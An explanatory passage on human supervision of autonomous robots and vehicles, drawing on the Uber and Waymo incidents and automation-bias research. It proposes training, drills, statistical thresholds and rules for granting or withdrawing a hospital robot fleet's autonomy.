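The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for nearly a third of it. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight while traveling the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

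The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for not guarding against complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Because of this tendency, operators are less likely to notice a failure when the system is more reliable. The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's cars had passed that way about 50,000 times.

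Lack of training doesn't explain the Uber crash. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks, used motorised dummies as pedestrians, and taught operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The NTSB ruled out experience and knowledge of the system as factors. The operator was watching television, so practice in reacting to pedestrians didn't help.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second person who sat in each car and recorded unusual events. It gave that job to the operator behind the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Over ten months, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones and dismissed nine of them. More operators probably did the same, since Uber employed 254 in Tempe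 alone and checked so few videos. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of the operator in the crash, who had received a performance reward.

The car's design also relied on her. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. A hospital that introduces live watching in a new wing should therefore leave every protective function switched on.

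When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Each person could spend at most four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem. Such a camera can't show whether a driver who is looking at the road understands what they see.

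### Returning to a task the machine has been doing

At A3, supervisors don't have to watch for hours, but they have to make decisions about situations they haven't been following. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with help from an expert system that ranged from none to full automation. When the system failed and they had to decide for themselves, people who had worked with full automation took longer. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively following the problem instead of actively working on it.

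Later evidence from professionals is less clear. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied licensed operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators and didn't find the expected pattern, in which more automation improves performance in normal operation but worsens it when the automation fails. Nuclear operators train for years and work in crews, so the result is only mildly reassuring about a newly hired supervisor at a hospital desk. It also suggests that laboratory studies can't predict how large the effect will be in a given workplace.

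Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial process control, why good automation can leave people badly prepared. Her argument goes as follows:

1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. These include the hardest decisions.
2. People need practice to handle such decisions, and the automation takes that practice away.
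3. They have to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal operation.
4. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors can't.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument fits the hospital's desk only in part, because its supervisors are not allowed to steer the robots and losing that skill does little harm. Losing the ability to interpret a robot's situation matters much more. A porter who has driven the robots by hand for a month knows how close to the floor the cameras can see and what a wheel sounds like when something is caught under it. Someone hired after the move to A3 won't know these things unless the hospital teaches them.

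Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* that experience changes when people step in. In a simulator, 27 people each watched a robot explore four tunnels and could help it once per tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. The robot's movements were recorded in advance, so everyone saw the same problems. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall, and stepped in earlier than people with intermediate or substantial experience, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

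The experienced group had only five members. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four attempts as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Even so, the finding gives hospitals a reason to think about what they teach. Waiting is useful when a robot is stuck behind a trolley, because many such problems solve themselves, but after contact with a patient it could delay urgent help. The study can't show how experts behave when hazards are rare, because every tunnel contained a failure and the participants knew they might have to help.

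### When almost every call is harmless

A supervisor who takes 53 calls in a shift will stay awake but may miss the one real call because it looks like the other 52. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything stopped searching sooner.

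The hospital's 2% is close to the lowest of these rates. If its supervisors also missed 30% of the real calls, they would wrongly clear almost three a day, while the robots fail to call about only one hazard every two days. Most of the missed hazards would then be ones that a supervisor had reviewed and cleared. This is only an illustration, since a supervisor has more time than a participant in a fast search experiment and can talk to the ward.

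*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, soon challenged this result. When participants could correct their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare target but pressed the usual key out of habit. *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), by Wolfe's group, then showed that the problem remained with images more like real baggage. Both explanations probably apply to a desk where people press "continue" all day. To let people correct a habitual key press, the desk's software could hold back each "continue" for two seconds and show a cancel button. This would lengthen the hospital's response from 47 seconds to only 49.

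Supervisors may also defer to the machine's assessment. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about two thirds of cases.

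Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

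Suppose a hospital robot stops in front of a patient under a blanket and sends its supervisor the message "Laundry on the floor. Continue?" The picture shows what looks like a heap of cloth, and the last 50 calls involved no hazard. The robot was correct to call, but its message makes the supervisor less likely to notice the patient.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A machine can stop and send the right question but still receive the wrong answer. This happened with an automated vehicle on 12 January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that doesn't yet name a cause.

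Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt.

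Cruise's car in San Francisco had misjudged a collision and moved before anyone could intervene. In Austin, the car was stationary and a person had the chance to keep it there. It would have obeyed the law if it had stayed put until the bus withdrew its stop arms. The call made matters worse because it let the agent release a car that was already correctly stopped.

The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't said what the agent saw or why they answered as they did. The agent probably wasn't deferring to a suggestion, because the prompt, as the NTSB quotes it, didn't propose an answer. One guess is that the agent saw the other cars driving past and assumed that the signals were off. Another is that they pressed the usual button.

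In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. It requires agents to hold a driving licence, checks their driving history and criminal record, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. These checks select people who can recognise a flashing red light, but they don't ensure that an agent will notice one after a long run of harmless requests.

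Waymo also says that its cars can reject an agent's advice, but this one didn't, even though something had made it stop and request help. A machine that has detected signs of danger could require more than a one-word reply from a person before it moves. In the hospital, a robot whose contact strip is still pressed should refuse any order to start, and the desk staff should have to send someone to look.

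Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Investigators haven't established how many of these incidents involved remote staff. If a remote worker answered a car's question wrongly, better software for recognising buses solves the problem only if it also makes the question unnecessary or lets the car override the answer.

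### Remedies and the evidence for them

Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could do the same with recorded calls at a supervisor's desk. Several findings support this idea. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites five studies in which people who practised with frequent signals later did better than those who practised with rare ones, even when signals had become rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection in later periods with rare targets and no feedback. These findings come from simple detection tasks, so the hospital would have to check whether the method works at a desk.

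Five planted hazards per shift would raise the share of calls that involve a hazard from 2% to about 10%, or 6 out of 58. In Wolfe's first experiment, people missed about half as many targets when the target rate was 10% as when it was 1%. The recordings should include disguised hazards, such as the patient under the blanket, because obvious ones would teach supervisors to look only for obvious ones. The supervisor's answer to a planted call must never reach a real robot, and the planted call should vanish if a real call is waiting. One serious risk is that supervisors might mistake a real emergency for a test, because most of the hazards they see would be tests. The desk should reveal that a call was planted only after the supervisor has dealt with it.

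Rotation helps mainly with long periods of watching. Besides Mackworth's half-hour breaks, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Uber's limit of two hours before a break looks too long in comparison. The person who watches the robot in the hospital's new wing could swap places with someone at the desk every 30 minutes. Rotation does less for a supervisor who approves calls out of habit, because the habit remains after the break.

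Most supervisors can prepare for the worst calls only in a simulator, because they meet real ones once in several years. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Real emergencies could never provide that many repetitions. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well as particular responses. For the hospital, one such strategy would be to keep the robot still and send someone to look whenever the picture and the robot's message don't match. Driving a robot by hand for an hour each month would also teach supervisors what its cameras can't see.

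One way to reduce deference is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar methods with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's help. Across the three methods combined, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the system simply showed its suggestion with an explanation. People liked the methods less, and those who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited most. At the hospital's desk, the operator could answer "What is in front of the robot?" before seeing the suggestion "laundry". This might add a few seconds, which is acceptable while the robot is standing still. It wouldn't have prevented the mistake in Austin if the agent had no suggestion to defer to.

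A second opinion can fail as a safeguard because two people can make the same error. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found that crews of two were no less prone to errors from automation bias than people working alone. The second supervisor should therefore answer before seeing the first one's decision. If the two disagree, the robot stays where it is.

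Supervisors also need to be able to stop a robot without fear of punishment. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a person's readiness to report a signal depends partly on the consequences they expect. A supervisor who gets a complaint whenever a stop makes a lunch delivery late will want more evidence before stopping the next robot. After the Tempe crash, Uber allowed any employee of its self-driving division to raise a safety concern and request that testing stop, but the NTSB didn't measure whether the policy made anyone safer.

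Supervisors who are free to stop the robot will sometimes stop it needlessly. If each supervisor needlessly kept the robot waiting in 5% of harmless calls, porters would have to make about 23 extra trips a day. If that number rises, the hospital should discuss it with the whole team and not hold single stops against anyone. It should not hold mistakes against people who admit them either. Uber encouraged its operators to report their own violations, but using a phone at the wheel was grounds for dismissal, so they had a strong reason not to report it.

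A programme for the hospital could look like this. The amounts are assumptions, and the last column is the total for all supervisors.

| Measure | Amount | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Planted calls | 5 per supervisor and shift, 1 minute each | 45 minutes |
| Burst of recorded calls with feedback | 20 before each shift, half of them dangerous, 10 minutes in all | 90 minutes |
| Simulator practice and driving by hand | 2 hours a month for each of 15 employees | 60 minutes |
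| Independent second opinion after apparent contact or with someone apparently on the floor | 2 calls an hour, 1 minute each | 48 minutes |

The total is about four hours a day, or 6% of the desk's 72 staff hours. Someone else has to cover the desk during pre-shift and simulator practice, because two supervisors can't keep the waits short.

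## Testing the arrangement and deciding when to change the level

In the example hospital's new wing, the robots still work at A2, with someone watching live. Moving them to A3 would free that person for other work, so a manager will eventually ask whether the robots are ready. The desk has to be ready too, because it would take over from the watcher.

### LEA's thresholds

For a robot that works near people in an institution such as a care home, Eide and Holt give illustrative conditions for earning A3 under LEA:

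- at least 400 supervised hours in the same class of task at the same site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours that are "attributable to robot behaviour"
- correct use of the fallback ladder in at least 98% of cases
- no unresolved incident that involved an injury or a near miss

They describe these values as informed proposals that nobody has validated empirically. They suggest that ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care that runs until 2029, could supply the data to calibrate them.

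A robot can lose A3 much faster than it earns it. If the robot stops meeting the conditions, LEA suspends its grant and automatically lowers the robot by one level. A minor injury or a near miss also leads to suspension. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, leads to revocation. Many hospital patients are vulnerable, so bruising a patient's foot in a ward corridor could lead to revocation.

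Each grant covers only one robot, so the other 39 would keep theirs after such an injury. The hospital should suspend every robot with the same software until somebody has found the cause.

### What 400 hours can show

Suppose a robot gets through all 400 hours without an intervention. If interventions occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). At 95% confidence, the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

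e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 ÷ T

For 400 hours, r is 0.0075 per hour, or 0.75 per 100 hours, which is three times LEA's limit. To show a rate of 0.25 per 100 hours, the robot would need to run for 3.0 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200 hours without an intervention.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on software agents, applies the same reasoning to separate trials. After ten flawless trials, the true failure rate could still be 25.9%. By the same formula, a robot must use the fallback ladder correctly 149 times in a row to show that it does so at least 98% of the time. A good robot may need the ladder only ten times in 400 hours, so most of this evidence must come from staged faults.

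LEA's limit also allows one intervention in 400 hours. The table compares that test with the stricter one.

| Robot's true rate per 100 hours | Chance of passing with at most one intervention in 400 hours | Chance of passing with none in 1,200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.01% |

LEA's test passes one in five robots whose intervention rate is three times the limit. The stricter test almost never passes such robots, but it rejects 70% of those well within the limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a power analysis, in which a team works out beforehand how many observations it needs to detect a difference that matters. For example, a test of about 4,740 hours that allows at most six interventions would pass 80% of robots with a true rate of 0.1 per 100 hours and only 5% of those with a rate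 of 0.25. The test would take one robot more than six months of nonstop running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that a record that is too short can't justify more autonomy, even when every outcome has been good.

Running a few robots for several weeks gives better evidence than pooling the hours of all 40 over a short period. Pooling would be quicker, since 40 robots running nonstop collect 1,200 hours in 30, but those 30 hours might not include a weekend, a flu outbreak or a broken lift. LEA also requires a record for each robot. If one person watched one robot at a time, 40 robots would need 16,000 hours of watching, or about 30 weeks' work for all 15 desk employees.

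### What counts as an intervention

The example fleet makes 50 calls per 100 robot-hours and meets about one real hazard in that time. Whether it passes LEA's test depends on the definition of an intervention.

| What counts as an intervention | Rate per 100 hours | Within the limit of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 50 | No |
| Every call that needs a person | 1 | No |
| Every hazard the robots fail to call about | 0.05 | Yes |

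LEA's wording, "attributable to robot behaviour", leaves unclear which calls count. A call about a patient's fall may not count, because the robot didn't cause the fall, while a false call would, because it comes from the robot's behaviour. On that reading, the fleet would fail because of its harmless calls.

Other definitions of an intervention lead to other results. In tests of a robot model, *Habilis-β* (2026) counts an intervention when the robot doesn't finish a task in time or an operator aborts the run. By that rule, waiting too long behind a bed would count against a delivery robot, but driving past a collapsed patient and delivering lunch on time would not. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) instead measures the share of time in which an intervention is active. If each call takes four minutes, the fleet's share is 3.3%, which can't be compared with LEA's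 limit. The survey warns that such figures depend heavily on the detector's calibration and threshold, and recommends publishing both alongside the figures.

A robot's intervention rate also depends on who is supervising it, so the rate can change even when the robot has not. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one experienced participant stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently, and some novices changed their approach as they went along.

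For a safety decision, the hospital could count an intervention if someone might have come to harm without it and the robot either caused the danger or failed to call. Even then, 0.25 per 100 hours is a generous limit for a large fleet. If all 40 robots ran nonstop at that rate, people would have to step in 2.4 times a day. The hospital would do better to start from the number of missed hazards it could tolerate across the fleet. If that number is one a month, the robots need three months without a miss to show that they meet it.

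### When the number of calls falls

Fewer calls may mean that the robots are missing more hazards, though a manager will probably conclude that the robots have improved. In the earlier threshold example, letting the robots call only when strongly in doubt cut calls by almost 90% but nearly quadrupled the missed hazards. A much better detector could cut calls to about 19 a day without missing more hazards than before.

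The number of calls that need a person helps tell these cases apart. It would stay at 9.5 a day with the better detector but fall to 8.1 with the looser threshold. A difference this small could take a month or two to distinguish from chance, and it would also appear if patients had fewer accidents.

Supervisors' corrections are ambiguous too. *The Digital Apprentice* notes that a low correction rate can come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests comparing approvals with what happens afterwards. If reviewers approve more of an agent's proposals unchanged but later have to undo more of them, the agent isn't ready for promotion. In the hospital, the equivalent of undoing a change is sending a porter to rescue a robot that a supervisor had just told to continue.

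### Four measures to read together

| Measure | Where the figures come from | How it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Recordings in which no robot called | Robots that call about everything miss very little |
| Slowest response times | The time within which the desk answers 99% of calls, in the busiest hours | Supervisors can answer quickly without looking |
| Correctness of answers | Planted calls and second opinions | Supervisors can be careful but too slow |
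| Performance in a staged surge | A drill with many calls at once | A good surge result says nothing about calls the robots never make |

Missed escalations are the hardest to measure because the robots don't report them. Reviewers who watch random recordings find very few. If they check 300 decisions in which the robot didn't escalate and find no missed hazard, the true share could still be 1%. The fleet makes about 47,500 such decisions a day, so 1% would be 475 missed hazards a day.

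Starting from the ward's own records is more productive. For every fall, injury or complaint, the hospital can check which robots passed by and what their sensors recorded. It can also run a different AI model over all the recordings and have people review whatever is flagged. A small random sample is still useful for finding problems that neither method is designed to find.

Privacy rules may restrict these reviews. In Eide and Holt's care-home example, the robot relies mainly on thermal and depth sensors, and staff may use colour video only for fault diagnosis, for a limited time and with explicit authorisation. A hospital with such a policy would have to review thermal recordings or get permission in advance to use colour video for safety reviews.

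While the robots are still at A2, the live watcher can find missed escalations directly. The robots should call the desk just as they would at A3, while the watcher separately notes every hazard. Any noted hazard without a matching call is a missed escalation. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out a problem that still applies here, as it does to all supervised trials: they measure failures under review, but the operator needs to know the failure rate without review. For example, a watcher who stops a robot just before it reaches a drip stand never learns whether it would have stopped by itself.

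To measure correct answers, the hospital can use the planted calls from the desk's training programme, which provide about 315 cases a week with a known solution. It should set a separate minimum for each of the four measures, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Eide and Holt illustrate this with an invented robot that scores 857 overall but receives only a conditional result, because it scores 720 on unfamiliar tasks and surroundings, where the minimum is 750.

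### Four drills

Rare events are unlikely to happen during a trial, so the hospital has to stage them, and it should use real robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project on a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Monitoring software detected the faults researchers introduced, but experiments on a physical testbed showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation were not. During a drill, patients should be elsewhere, and a staff member should stand beside each moving robot, ready to stop it.

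| Drill | How to stage it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard outside the catalogue | Place a warm dummy under a blanket, half out of a wheelchair | The robot passes without calling, or a supervisor clears the call as laundry |
| Many calls at once | Send 40 calls to the desk within a minute, with one urgent call among the last | The urgent call waits behind routine ones, a call expires and nobody goes to the robot, or wrong answers increase |
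| A lost connection | Cut the link while a robot is in a lift, near a fire door or about to receive a command | The robot carries on as normal, blocks the door or later obeys the old command, or the desk doesn't notice |
| An absent supervisor | Leave a call unanswered at three in the morning, then open another and walk away | The robot moves off, or nobody reaches it before its fallback state stops being safe |

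A drill with one dummy under one blanket tests a single case. To show that they catch 95% of unlisted hazards, the robots would need to recognise 59 different ones in a row, chosen to resemble what happens on the wards. The supplier shouldn't see these hazards beforehand. Once the supplier adds a hazard to the catalogue, that hazard no longer tests how the robots handle unlisted ones, so the next drill needs new hazards.

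Most of the surge can be recorded calls, so the hospital doesn't have to block its corridors with 40 robots. A few real robots should take part to show whether two of them head for the same waiting bay. Three supervisors can't answer 40 four-minute calls quickly, so the desk passes if it deals with the urgent call first, keeps giving correct answers, and gets someone to each robot while the robot can still wait safely.

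The connection drill should also test what the robot does when it can't reach its usual stopping place. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines that must retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as signal loss. Its developers treated flying too close to surfaces and colliding with mine infrastructure as hazards. A hospital robot that heads for a waiting bay may similarly find a bed parked across it, so the drill should include a blocked bay.

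Opening a call and walking away tests whether the system counts an opened call as dealt with. If the countdown stops as soon as a supervisor clicks on the call, the ward's telephone will never ring. Of the night staff, only the person standing beside the robot should know about this drill in advance.

### What a software update does to earlier evidence

A test record applies to the software version that produced it. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that testing permit applications must state the driving software's version so that the department can track risks by version.

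Which test results remain valid after an update depends on what the update changes. A new loudspeaker message may affect only how people react to the robot. New software for recognising people invalidates the figures on missed escalations and possibly the staffing calculation, because the robots may call more or less often. Results from the desk's planted calls remain useful as long as the screens and the robots' messages stay the same.

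Repeating the whole trial after every update would be safest but may be impractical. Four robots running nonstop need 12.5 days to collect 1,200 hours, so if the supplier released a new version every two weeks, the hospital would be testing almost all the time. Refusing updates isn't safe, since they may fix dangerous faults. Eide and Holt's care-home robot changes its behaviour only through versioned releases that have passed regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. Eide and Holt don't specify how many supervised hours should follow a release.

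A reasonable compromise for the hospital has three steps:

1. Run the new version on old recordings, including every known hazard. If it would miss a hazard that the old version recognised, the hospital rejects it.
2. Repeat the drills with unlisted hazards and lost connections.
3. Install the update on four robots, with someone watching them live, and wait for 1,200 clean hours before updating the rest.

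Old recordings can't show how people would have reacted if the new version had moved differently, so the third step is necessary even when the first two go well. For an urgent security fix, the hospital could shorten the third step and temporarily keep the updated robots out of the busiest corridors.

### How California grants and withdraws permission

The California DMV requires a manufacturer of light driverless vehicles to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Removing the safety driver is the closest equivalent to moving from A2 to A3.

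The mileage alone is weak evidence about serious crashes. By the formula above, 50,000 miles without a serious crash can't rule out a rate as high as one in about 17,000 miles. Cruise expected collisions like the one in San Francisco to recur at most once in 10 million miles. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers must therefore also submit a safety case. For vehicles at driving levels 4 and 5, they must add data on collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The department must then judge whether the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

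In California, a manufacturer needs fresh approval to change the driving level, the area, the type of road, the hours or the vehicle model, to remove a restriction, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For most vehicles, approval requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. The hospital could adopt nearly the same list for its robots. It should add new software to the list, since California's covers software only when it causes one of the other changes.

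The California DMV can also withdraw autonomy in stages. It may reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle again, which is in effect a return to A2. It can do this immediately if there is an imminent hazard. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. An open federal recall of the driving software can lead to immediate suspension, but only for the recalled vehicles.

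California leaves these decisions to officials, while LEA's demotion is automatic. An automatic rule is faster and harder to dispute, but it can demote a robot because of bad luck. If the hospital checked LEA's limit every 400 hours, a robot with a true rate of exactly 0.25 per 100 hours would fail about a quarter of the checks. Running nonstop, it would lose its level almost six times a year. If the hospital demoted it only after four interventions in 400 hours, it would lose its level less than once in two years, but a robot whose rate tripled would keep its level for about seven weeks on average.

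The hospital can combine the two approaches. An injury or a missed hazard should immediately suspend A3 for every robot with the same software, while a rising intervention rate should suspend it only after passing the higher limit. For smaller problems, a restriction may be enough, such as keeping the robots out of the new wing at night.

### Checklist for an assessor

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, ask for a safety case that covers a system inside and outside its defined operating context. The safety case must show that the system recognises the boundary of that context and crosses it safely. Their guidance deals with a single system before deployment, so an assessor of the hospital also has to examine the desk, the whole fleet and later changes.

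| What to check | Reason to refuse A3 |
|---|---|
| Who makes each of the seven safety decisions | The documents give only a level |
| Who releases a robot after contact with a person | The robot can release itself |
| How the robot detects that it is leaving its operating conditions | At least one condition has no sensor or data feed |
| Whether the slowest responses beat the shortest deadlines | The hospital has only averages |
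| Where a robot waits if nobody answers | It needs the desk's help to get there |
| How often the robots fail to call | The hospital counts only the calls they make |
| Whether the desk can cope with its busiest hour | The only evidence is a ratio of robots to supervisors |
| Whether supervisors recognise rare hazards | The only evidence is attendance at a course |
| Whether the desk's remote commands are lawful and safe | A supervisor can start a robot without seeing its surroundings |
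| How many hours the trial lasted and what counted as an intervention | The hours are too few for the claimed rate, or the definition is missing |
| What happened in the four drills | The hospital ran them only in simulation |
| What ends A3, and who can halt the whole fleet | Nobody on the night shift has that authority |
| Which changes require new evidence | The evidence comes from an older software version, and nobody has assessed the difference |
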